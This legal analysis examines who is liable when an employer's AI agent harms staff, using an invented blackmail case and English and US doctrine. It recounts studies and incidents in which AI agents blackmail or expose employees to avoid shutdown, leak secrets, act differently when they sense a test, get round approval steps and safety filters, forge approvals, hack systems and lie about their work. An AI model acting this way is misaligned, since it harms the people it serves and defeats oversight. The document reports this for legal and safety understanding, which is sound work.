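# Who is legally responsible when an employer's AI agent coerces or harms its staff

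## The agent, the companies behind it and the injured worker

Liability for workplace AI agents concerns who must compensate a worker when software acting for an employer threatens, exposes or otherwise harms them. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and can act, for example by sending messages, without a person approving each step. England, the United States and the European Union have no single statute for such cases, so an injured worker has to rely on existing law about negligence, harassment, personal data, employment and defective products. Most of that law was developed for human wrongdoers and for machines that did only what someone had set them to do.

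The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's guidance for English lawyers, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), deals only with harm that nobody caused deliberately. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that this statement does not bind the courts. However, Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that courts and practitioners have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) put similar questions to a group of more than twenty lawyers, academics and company representatives. Some members came from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which would be likely defendants. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) records that most of the group thought judge-made law could handle many cases, though they expected claimants to have serious trouble with proof.

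### What a workplace agent can read and do

Copilot Cowork is an agent inside Microsoft's office suite, Microsoft 365, and was still in preview in June 2026. Microsoft says it can send email, post in Teams chats, manage a calendar and search the organisation for documents and messages. Cowork works through the account of the employee who uses it, so it reaches only what that employee may see. Before a sensitive action, such as sending an email, the user gets a prompt to approve or cancel it. If the user picks "Don't ask again", Microsoft says, the agent skips the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation.

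Other agents have permissions of their own. An administrator can let an agent read a document site or send email from a mailbox without tying it to any one person's account. Microsoft requires an administrator's consent for this because the agent could reach several users' data directly. A newer design gives the agent a user identity in the company directory, with its own email address. In one example from Microsoft, staff email purchase requests to a procurement "AI teammate", which checks the finance systems and replies that the request has been approved or escalated.

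An agent of this last type can do damage without dramatic misbehaviour. Microsoft warns that such an agent may have access to content that some people in a conversation aren't allowed to see, and that, without guardrails, anyone who can interact with it may receive answers based on everything it can access. An email that one employee forwards to the agent may later appear in its reply to another.

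Many of these systems run unattended. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public documentation of 30 leading agents as of the end of 2025. On six of the business platforms, an event such as a new email could trigger an agent, which then carried out its task with no human involved. Four of the 30 agents had no documented way to stop them. The researchers did not test the products, so some agents may have controls that are not documented.

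### Advice and action

A chatbot mostly does harm through a person who acts on its output. It can draft a cruel message about a colleague, but somebody has to send it, whereas an agent can send the message itself. Labour Guide's *AI gone rogue* (2025), an article by lawyers at the South African firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr, coins the terms "advisory liability" and "agent liability" for these two situations. If a person sends the message, the worker can point to a human wrongdoer, and an employer is often liable for what its employees do. If the agent sends it without anyone's involvement, the worker has to trace the harm to whoever chose the agent, set its permissions or failed to monitor it.

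The line between advice and action depends on the product's settings. Cowork is close to advice when it prompts for approval, and moves closer to action once a user has told it to stop asking. An approval step can also fail. A member of IMDA's group described an agent that had fixed a software bug and needed authorisation from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way round the restriction and released the fix without authorisation.

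### Who controls what

The developer is the company that trains the underlying AI model. It selects the training data, tests the model for safety and builds in guardrails that limit unsafe output. It also restricts how customers may use the model, and can cut off those who access it over the internet. It sees little of what customers do with the model from day to day.

The supplier builds a workplace agent on that model and sells it to employers. It writes the agent's standing instructions, chooses its tools and decides whether the product has approval steps and records of the agent's actions. The supplier is sometimes also the model's developer, but more often they are separate companies. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so one flaw in a model could appear in many suppliers' products.

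The employer is the "deployer" in the language of AI regulation because it puts the agent to use. It decides which mailboxes the agent may read, whether the agent may send or delete messages, what job it does and who supervises it. The employer therefore has much influence over the agent's autonomy, meaning how much it may do without a person's approval. An employer that builds an agent in-house also takes on the supplier's role. This can happen when employees build agents themselves, like those Tilo (2026) describes in *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds*.

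The worker has almost no control over the agent and usually has no contract with its supplier or developer. Under the doctrine of privity, only the parties to a contract can ordinarily enforce it, so she cannot normally sue on a supplier's promise to the employer that the agent was safe.

No single company controls the whole agent. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent made with the software company HubSpot's agent builder as a joint product of the platform and the business customer, neither of which can fully see the other's contribution. Microsoft provides identity and policy controls for other companies' agents but does not enforce how those agents behave while they run. It leaves the customer's IT department to block any that lack the required controls. Employers also have little public safety information when they buy an agent. In the index, 69 of the 104 safety entries for enterprise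 agents had none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, cites this spread of responsibility and the difficulty of tracing a harm to a particular design choice as reasons to doubt whether existing liability rules are suitable.

Pinsent Masons report the Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does when it runs that way. This view is harder to apply if the employer chose to switch off human input.

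### The case of Dana

In this invented case, Dana is a manager whose employer has bought an AI agent from a supplier, which built it on a developer's model. The agent handles internal correspondence, so the employer lets it read all staff mail and send messages without approval. The mail contains Dana's plan to switch the agent off and evidence that she is having an affair. The agent threatens in a message to her to tell her colleagues about the affair unless she drops the plan. She does not drop it, and the agent tells them. Dana develops depression, which her doctor diagnoses, and she resigns. Nobody at the employer, the supplier or the developer intended any of this.

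The threat is modelled on a test, recounted by Labour Guide, in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive. The case is hard because no human intended the threat. IMDA's group thinks that when an agent does what it was told, the law can "look through" it to the person who gave the instruction. But nobody told this agent to threaten Dana, so claims that require deliberate wrongdoing by a person are harder to make. She has better prospects with claims about carelessness, the state of the product or the handling of her data.

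She has suffered four separate harms, and a law that compensates one of them may give nothing for another:

- The threat put her in fear, and would have done so even if the agent had never carried it out. English negligence law does not compensate distress that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness, so this harm belongs mainly to the law on harassment.
- The disclosure cost her privacy and her standing at work. The affair was real, and truth is a defence to defamation, which leaves data protection and privacy law. Those laws may also cover the agent's earlier reading of her mail.
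- The depression is a diagnosed illness, and that brings it within the law of personal injury.
- The lost job means lost pay. Because Dana resigned, a claim for dismissal depends on whether the employer's conduct entitled her to leave. She might instead recover lost earnings as a consequence of the illness, if she can establish liability for the illness itself.

### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to someone to whom the defendant owes a duty of care. An employer clearly owes its staff that duty. Whether a developer owes it to a customer's employee is much less certain, and IMDA's group worried about creating a duty to the world at large. According to the barrister Mandagere (2026) in *You could be liable for not using AI*, the Taskforce thinks a model developer may owe a duty where foreseeable use leads to foreseeable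 harm. To decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, a court will often need to examine how the defendant selected and tested the AI, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. In American law, an employer's carelessness can take the form of negligent selection, which is failing to check an agent properly before engaging it, or negligent supervision (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*).

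Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was careless. Its main use here is in product law, where the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between the two. Under EU law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The EU's new product liability rules apply to AI systems that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. In the United States, according to Gabison and Xian, an injured person can claim against anyone in the supply chain. But American courts may judge a product's design by comparing it with the alternatives that existed, which comes close to asking whether the maker was careless.

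Vicarious liability makes one person, most often an employer, liable for a wrong committed by another, most often an employee, even if the first person was not at fault. An AI agent is not a legal person, so on the Taskforce's view nobody can be vicariously liable for the agent's own conduct. Dana's employer could still be vicariously liable for a human employee whose carelessness led to the harm, such as an administrator who gave the agent access to every mailbox without good reason. The employer also has a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work, which means it remains responsible for that duty even after giving the task to someone else. Mandagere repeats the Taskforce's example of a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool and cannot escape liability to a patient by blaming the tool's maker.

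Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of that kind, and the exact way it came about generally does not matter. IMDA's group gave the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might cause financial loss. On the same reasoning, Dana's employer need not have predicted a blackmail message if it could have expected that an agent with access to everyone's mail might cause psychiatric injury, though whether it could have expected this is open to argument. *Acting with AI* (2026), discussing American law, is more sceptical. It argues that neither developer nor user can predict the path an agent will take, and that even if harm in general is foreseeable, this does not settle how to divide fault among several parties. Some of the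 Singapore group replied, in effect, that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably and that those who deploy them accept the risk. Unpredictability can still help a defendant argue that it took reasonable care, since a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict.

To prove causation, a claimant must usually show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. Dana would have to show, for instance, that narrower permissions or a working approval step would have stopped the messages, and that the messages made her ill, rather than strain she was already under. The agent's written reasoning may be unreliable evidence, even if it looks like a confession. IMDA cautions that a model generates such text in the same way as its other output, and that the text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Mandagere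 explains that an English judge may treat a claimant's evidence generously where the defendant's own breach caused the gap in proof, as when a supplier failed to record inputs that it should have recorded. The Taskforce compares an autonomous system to a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain of causation. If courts accept the comparison, the employer could not escape liability merely because the threat was the agent's own "decision".

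### The routes open to Dana

Dana could pursue several of these claims together, but she could not recover the same loss twice. In the United States, workers' compensation, a no-fault insurance scheme, usually replaces a negligence claim against the employer for an injury at work. In data protection law, the "controller" is the body that decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf.

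| Legal route | Defendant | What Dana must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | Employer | A wrong by a person for whom the employer answers, closely connected with that person's work |
| Employer's own duty of care | Employer | An unsafe system of work that caused foreseeable psychiatric injury |
| Workers' compensation (US) | Employer, through its insurance | An injury that arose from the work and that the state's scheme covers |
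| Harassment and retaliation law | Mainly the employer | Conduct that meets the statute's test, and a basis for attributing it to the employer |
| Data protection and privacy | Employer as controller, sometimes the supplier as processor | Unlawful use or disclosure of her data, and resulting damage |
| Constructive dismissal | Employer | A serious breach of her employment contract, and resignation because of it |
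| Product liability | Supplier or developer | A defect, damage of a kind the law covers, and a causal link |
| Negligence outside employment | Supplier or developer | A duty owed to her, a lack of reasonable care, and foreseeable harm that resulted |

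## What tests and reported incidents show

The threat to Dana follows a study that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June 2025. The study tested whether 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, would act against the business that had deployed them. Every model did so in at least some runs. Anthropic calls this "agentic misalignment", meaning that a model chooses a harmful act on its own because the act serves its goal or prevents its replacement. All the workplaces, people and companies in the study were fictional.

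### The 2025 blackmail study

Each model played "Alex", an agent that oversaw a company's email. Alex could read all of it and send messages without approval, as Dana's agent can. The mail revealed that Kyle, a new executive, was having an affair. In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a simulated mail program and came across the affair and a plan to shut Alex down. It listed five options, including doing nothing and asking Kyle for a discussion, and then sent him a veiled threat. For the main experiments, Anthropic supplied the mail as text so it could run each scenario 100 times per model.

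The researchers varied two pressures. One was the threat of replacement, with mail indicating that a new system would take over from Alex later that day. The other was a conflict of goals, with Alex instructed to serve American interests while the company was turning to a global strategy. Some runs had both pressures, some had one, and the control runs had neither. The researchers also closed off harmless alternatives by including mail which implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that any successor to Kyle would agree with him.

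A separate scenario, set at a military contractor, tested whether models would leak confidential defence blueprints. The model received a request for them, supposedly from a rival company, and could choose to send them. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of seven models, out of the 16 tested, did harm.

| Model (2025) | Blackmail: replacement threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement threat alone | Leak: goal conflict alone |
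|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

A model can do well in one column and badly in the next. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed Kyle when it faced only the threat of replacement, but it leaked the blueprints almost every time. Llama 4 Maverick's rate in the first column rose from zero to 12% after a small addition to the prompt. In the control runs, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in a single Llama 4 Maverick run. Anthropic concluded that the threats and conflicts had caused the behaviour. This is only partly reassuring for employers, because they regularly replace software and change strategy.

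In some runs, the agent harmed Kyle without blackmailing him. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once told his wife about the affair in a message disguised as an automated security alert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole company. Dana suffered both a threat and a disclosure of this kind, and the blackmail rates exclude such disclosures. Anthropic also wrote a scenario, which it called extremely contrived, where an executive was dying in a server room and the agent could cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models tested cancelled it in at least some runs.

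Anthropic then instructed Claude Opus 4 not to reveal personal affairs or use them as leverage, and not to disclose confidential information outside the company. Blackmail fell from 96% to 37%, and leaks fell from 96% to 75%. An employer that relied only on such instructions would therefore struggle to show that it took reasonable care, at least if its agent ran on a model of that generation.

The study has weaknesses as a guide to real offices. The models had to choose between failure and harm, whereas a real agent could usually complain, wait or ask someone else. Anthropic also concedes that the prompts placed information about the affair and the shutdown close together, which may have encouraged the models to use all the information they were given.

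Anthropic also tested whether models resorted to blackmail only because they thought the scenario was a test. It asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model wrote that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs, and it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those. When it wrote that it was in a test, it blackmailed him in 6.5% of runs. The tests may therefore understate what the model would do in a real office. Anthropic does not treat this as settled, because a model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence.

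### Newer models

Anthropic has since traced the behaviour to a gap in its safety training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety data for the Claude 4 models came overwhelmingly from chat conversations, with no examples of a model using tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues think that, without relevant training, the model fell back on patterns from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous machines, and treated the prompt as the opening of a drama. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

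When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI refused to do harm, its misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has committed blackmail in this test.

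The zero may not show how the models would behave outside the test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models. Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was in a test, and Anthropic does not trust the result to represent real extreme situations, according to a passage from the model's system card (its safety report) quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

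Models from other developers now also tend to pass the published scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a rerun of the blackmail and espionage tests in which the models either rejected the harmful act or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal. On this account, a real test needs harder and less public scenarios.

Lynch and colleagues went looking for such scenarios in mid-2026, and several of their simulations put employees at risk in ways that the blackmail test does not cover:

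- A user asked an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro for material about a fellow board member. The agent found a restricted personnel note about an inquiry into his relationship with a former subordinate, and drafted a deniable threat to secure his vote. Here a person asked for the leverage, so the victim would have a human wrongdoer to pursue.
- In a cybersecurity job, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes and forged a colleague's name as the approver. A real employee in her place could face discipline for something she never did.
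- Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company was misreporting a safety result. It could not contact outsiders itself, so it gave a junior researcher the evidence and helped her word a post for a chat channel shared with researchers at other AI companies, although she had said she might lose her job.

The researchers searched deliberately for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so they warn against reading their rates as a ranking.

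System cards from later in 2026 suggest that the main worry has shifted from models protecting themselves to models being overzealous in their tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than an earlier Opus model on the company's automated audit of misaligned behaviour. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's system card, notes that the model sometimes worked around safety filters to finish a task and was relatively prone to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. A colleague who falsely claims to have permission might get such an agent to open someone's personnel file.

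### Incidents outside the tests

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to confirm that an employer's AI agent has blackmailed or harassed one of its staff. Reports of harm by real agents vary widely in quality, and the one closest to Dana's case has the weakest evidence.

In *Rogue agents and shadow AI*, a TechCrunch article, Bellan (2026) reports a story from Barmak Meftah, a partner at the venture capital firm Ballistic Ventures. Meftah said that when an employee tried to stop an agent from doing what it was trained to do, the agent searched the employee's inbox, found some inappropriate emails and threatened to forward them. Meftah was describing someone else's experience, and he is not neutral, because his firm invests in cybersecurity and benefits if businesses fear their own agents. A court would want the messages, the agent's logs or evidence from the employee before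 accepting the story.

The evidence for the attack by MJ Rathbun in February 2026 is much better, because most of the attack took place in public. Willison (2026) describes how an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent offered a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, rejected the change. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Lynch and colleagues interpret the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

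It is less certain how far the agent acted alone. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and warns that people have passed off human activity as the work of agents elsewhere. For a while nobody claimed the agent. Shambaugh later wrote, in a post reproduced by Longterm Wiki, that its operator had come forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent stayed online for six days after the attack.

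Shambaugh's experience shows how hard it can be to contain the damage. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he complains that a news article about the attack then attributed invented quotations to him, apparently made up by another AI. But Shambaugh was a volunteer with no employer that had chosen the agent, and the person who had chosen it was anonymous. An employee attacked by their employer's agent could identify a defendant more easily, and if the employer did nothing for six days after a complaint, that would be strong evidence of poor supervision.

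Other well-documented incidents involve a different kind of harm. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three in a scan of about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, and the fourth only later, because the scan had missed some of the records. If a developer can overlook an intrusion by its own model, the absence of confirmed workplace cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) covers a test at the UK's AI Security Institute that also reached outsiders.

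Agents in ordinary use have also overstepped to finish a job. An agent deleted a Meta researcher's mail, which did damage without threatening anyone. In Australia, a request to book a place in a full fitness class led to the country's first known hack by an autonomous AI, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Hacking by OpenAI's agents has already led to a lawsuit. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects incidents from public reports, lists many agents that deceived their users, mostly about work they had not done. One repeatedly claimed to have fixed a software fault and made up data to support the claim.

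### Foreseeability

Anthropic's study has made it easier to show that harm like Dana's was foreseeable, because it describes an agent with almost the same access as the one her employer used and includes advice on reducing the risk. Anthropic recommends that a person approve any action with irreversible consequences, that users compare what an agent can read with what the people it deals with need to know, and that they be careful about strongly instructing it to pursue a goal. Dana's employer went against the first two recommendations by requiring no approval and giving its agent access to all staff mail.

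The test is what a reasonable employer would have known, even if the employer's own managers do not read AI research. The warnings have reached the HR trade press. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026) tells employers to pay attention to an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry, in which an agent called Cass disclosed secrets. Meftah's story is poor proof that an agent threatened anyone, but its publication helps to show that employers had notice of the danger.

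A developer can less easily plead ignorance, since it usually ran the tests. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that in American product cases, manufacturers' internal risk assessments routinely serve as evidence of the hazards they knew or could have known about. A system card could be used the same way. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 described the blackmail, so the company could hardly argue later that nobody had foreseen it. Developers therefore have a reason to test less or publish less, because thorough, published tests can be used as evidence against them. The developer can answer that publication warned its customers, who then chose how much access to give the agent.

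Legal writers disagree about how precisely a defendant must foresee the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that negligence under UK law is a poor fit for people who use AI agents, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt and its user cannot foresee them all. It accepts that this defence will weaken as the dangers become common knowledge. *Acting with AI* discusses the legal scholar Lior's argument that courts should look at alignment failures as a class, even if nobody could predict the particular failure. The paper agrees that this helps establish a duty of care.

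Defendants have a better argument about frequency. The study shows what models did when researchers had removed every harmless option, but it did not measure how often that situation arises at work. No model blackmailed anyone in the control runs, and Anthropic described the probability of such harm in real use as very low. English law does not require precautions against every conceivable accident. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that a cricket club was not negligent when a ball struck a woman in the road, because balls left the ground so rarely that a reasonable club could disregard the risk.

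Claimants can cite a later decision, *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), in which the Privy Council held that a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk without a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. An approval step for messages about an employee's private life costs little. Restricting an agent to the mailboxes it needs may cost more, particularly if the employer bought it to search everything. The low frequency of blackmail therefore affects how much an employer had to spend on prevention, but it is a weak excuse for omitting a cheap safeguard.

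*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The monitoring found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs, or two in a million, and no overtly malicious acts. A defendant would call that rate negligible, while a claimant could argue that an agent producing 10,000 outputs a day could, at the upper limit of that rate, make an unauthorised transfer every 50 days. The true rate may be far lower, and results from a company that monitors its model closely may not apply to an ordinary office.

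Much will depend on which model the agent was running on the day of the threat. Dana can cite a 96% blackmail rate from the developer's own tests if it was Claude Opus 4, but the defendants can cite a rate of zero if it was a later Claude model. She would then have to answer with Anthropic's doubts about the zero result, which Kutasov and colleagues say does not guarantee safety in all situations. The employer may not know which model it was, because the supplier usually chooses it, so Dana would need both companies' records.

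## Whether an employer answers for an agent as it does for an employee

If vicarious liability covered the agent as it covers human staff, Dana would not have to prove that her employer was careless. What her managers knew about blackmail tests would also matter much less.

### How vicarious liability works

In England, a claimant must prove three things to hold a defendant liable for another person's wrong. First, a person must have committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence or harassment, against the claimant. Second, that person must be the defendant's employee or have a relationship with the defendant that resembles employment. Third, the wrong must be closely enough connected with the work.

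An employer can be vicariously liable even if the claimant cannot sue the wrongdoer. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a husband's negligence injured his wife, who worked for the same employer. The law then barred her from suing her husband, but the Court of Appeal held the employer liable. The employee must still have committed a wrong, however. In *Staveley Iron & Chemical Co v Jones* (1956), the House of Lords rejected the idea that an employer could be vicariously liable for an employee who had not been negligent.

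Courts have since extended vicarious liability to some relationships other than employment. In 2012 the Supreme Court held a Catholic order vicariously liable for abuse by brothers who taught at a school, although the order did not employ them. The court considered, among other things, whether the brothers' work furthered the order's activity and how much control the order had over them. The doctrine still excludes independent contractors, so Dana's employer would not be vicariously liable for careless work by the supplier that built the agent.

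The usual test for the last step comes from Lord Nicholls in *Dubai Aluminium v Salaam* (2002). If the wrongful act is connected closely enough with acts the employer had authorised, a court can fairly treat the employee as having acted in the ordinary course of employment.

### The payroll leak at Morrisons

The UK Supreme Court found that the connection was not close enough in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)* (2020). Andrew Skelton worked in the supermarket chain's internal audit team and bore a grudge over a disciplinary warning. In November 2013 Morrisons gave him the task of sending payroll data for its entire workforce to its external auditors. He did so but kept a copy, which he later put on a public file-sharing site and sent anonymously to three newspapers. Skelton went to prison, and some of the affected employees sued Morrisons. The trial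 judge found that the company was not itself at fault but held it vicariously liable, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that result. Morrisons had authorised Skelton to send the data to the auditors, and publishing it online was not part of that task. His job had given him the opportunity to leak the data, but Lord Reed held that neither opportunity nor an unbroken chain of events from the job to the wrong is enough to make an employer liable. Skelton's motive also mattered a great deal. A note on the case by the barristers' chambers 5RB highlights the contrast between an employee furthering the employer's business, "however misguidedly", and one on a "frolic of his own". Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta, and Morrisons was not liable for it.

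Four years earlier, in *Mohamud v WM Morrison Supermarkets* (2016), the Supreme Court had held the same company liable for an assault by an attendant at one of its petrol stations. The attendant swore at a customer, followed him to his car, told him never to come back and beat him up. Lord Reed later explained that the attendant had been purporting to act about his employer's business when he ordered the customer off the premises. An employer may therefore be liable for an assault but not for a data leak, depending on whose purposes the employee was serving.

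### The American test

American lawyers call the doctrine *respondeat superior*, and ask whether the employee acted within the "scope of employment". The details vary by state. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, includes in that scope work the employer assigned and conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. A court applying that test would probably have decided Skelton's case the same way.

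Some American courts give less weight to whether the employee meant to serve the employer. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship opened valves on the dry dock that held it, and the flooding damaged the dock. He was not trying to serve the government, but the federal appeals court held it liable because the court regarded damage by sailors coming and going as a characteristic risk of the enterprise. California courts do not require an intent to serve the employer either, but they look for a real link with the work. In *Lisa M. v Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), the state's Supreme Court refused to hold a hospital vicariously liable for a technician who sexually assaulted a patient during an ultrasound examination.

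This difference would matter if courts extended the doctrine to software, because it is hard to say what a program's purpose was, but a court can ask whether a harm is a typical risk of using the program.

### Why the doctrine stops at software

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 is the fullest account of how English law treats the question. According to 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published*, the Master of the Rolls, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the Taskforce, and two other senior judges are members. The statement's drafters consulted on a first version in January and February 2026. One of them belongs to 5RB, so the chambers is not neutral when it calls the statement "authoritative". Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find the statement persuasive, though it does not bind them.

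The statement also has a limited scope. It covers only unintended harm, which is not a problem for Dana. But Whittaker, who sat on the expert group that supported the drafters, lists data protection among the subjects it excludes, so it gives Dana no guidance on one of her main claims about the disclosure.

The Taskforce reasons, as Mishcon de Reya explain it, that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable for the harm. An AI system is not a legal person, so the employer has no liability to take on. In *Broom v Morgan* the employer was liable even though the wife could not sue her husband, so the fact that nobody can sue the agent need not rule out vicarious liability. But the husband had broken a duty of care he owed his wife. The agent owes Dana no duty, so it commits no tort against her, however badly it behaves.

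American law reaches the same conclusion by different reasoning. A comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, which cannot legally be agents or principals. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user's legal position is the same as with any other faulty instrument. The comment dates from 2006, long before today's AI agents, but *Operational Agency* still describes AI as "mere property" under current American law. Most states have electronic commerce statutes that use the term "electronic agent". Those statutes can bind a business to a contract made by its software, but they do not make the software an employee. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court allowed a claim that a supplier of hiring software was the employers' agent, but the alleged agent was the company, not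 its software.

For English law, the Taskforce emphasizes what the software lacks, while the American *Restatement* emphasizes the person using it. The American approach is slightly more useful to Dana, because a person who uses an instrument can be liable for using it carelessly.

Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer (here, the employer) is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an agent's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. That prediction concerns causation, however, and a claimant would normally still have to prove carelessness. Where there is no fault, no contract and no special rule such as an employer's non-delegable duty to its staff, Freshfields report that "the risk of harm lies where it falls". In those circumstances, a blameless employer could be liable for a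 human clerk's wrong but not for identical conduct by an agent.

### Proposals to close the gap

Lim and Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, object to this difference. They argue that tort law should be "tech-impartial", neither encouraging nor discouraging a new technology that creates the same level of risk as the old way of working. In their view, victims should not lose rights because a business has replaced its staff with software. At present, an employer that automates a job also sheds its vicarious liability for whoever used to do it. They propose a statute that would make businesses vicariously liable for the AI they use.

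A court could in theory do something similar without legislation, by treating an autonomous machine as a legal agent but not a legal person, and holding its deployer liable for conduct that would be a tort if a human had done it. *Operational Agency* cites a precedent from Roman law, under which slaves had no legal personality but could trade with a fund their master had set aside. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but his liability for other dealings connected with the fund was limited to its value. His liability thus depended on the authority he had given the slave, and an employer gives an AI agent authority in roughly the same way when it sets the agent's permissions.

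English judges usually extend the law in small steps. Making an employer answer for an AI agent as it does for an employee would be a large one, because it would remove the first requirement of the doctrine. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that the Taskforce left some room for change by acknowledging that courts may find it hard to impose liability on AI providers for more autonomous systems unless tort law develops. The Taskforce did not propose any reform.

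Giving AI systems legal personality would remove the obstacle more directly, because an agent that was a legal person could commit a tort and its employer could then answer for it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised the idea of legal personality in a discussion paper, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. But the agent could also be the only one held liable, which would protect the companies behind it even if the agent had no money to pay damages. The legal scholar Michael Duffy has warned against ideas that might let those who profited from AI avoid liability in this way.

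*Operational Agency* suggests a more modest change that leaves the agent as property. A court would examine the system's behavior as evidence about the humans behind it. It would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent and its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and use its safety features to assess the standard of care its makers and users had applied. In Dana's case, this might reveal that the supplier had tuned the agent to put finishing tasks above almost everything else, or that the employer had removed its approval step. This would help her prove a human's fault, but it would not help her if all the humans had been careful, which is the situation vicarious liability is meant to cover.

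### Would blackmail be part of the agent's job?

If Parliament accepted Lim and Morgan's argument and applied the rules on employees unchanged to Dana's agent, she would easily satisfy the first two steps. The threat would be wrongful if a person had made it, and the agent works for the employer, within its business and under its control. She would find it much harder to show that the threat was closely connected with the agent's job.

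The agent can be compared to a human clerk who handles the internal mail, learns that Dana plans to abolish his post, finds evidence of her affair and threatens to expose her. The employer would cite Skelton's case and argue that the clerk was acting for himself. Dana could reply that Skelton took a private copy of the data and published it outside his work, whereas the clerk read the mail he was employed to read and sent his threat through the system he was employed to use. She might persuade a court, but the employer would probably win, because saving one's own job looks like a personal motive.

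A rule that treated people and software alike would apply the exceptions in employee law as well as its protections, so Dana would probably also lose against the agent's deployer.

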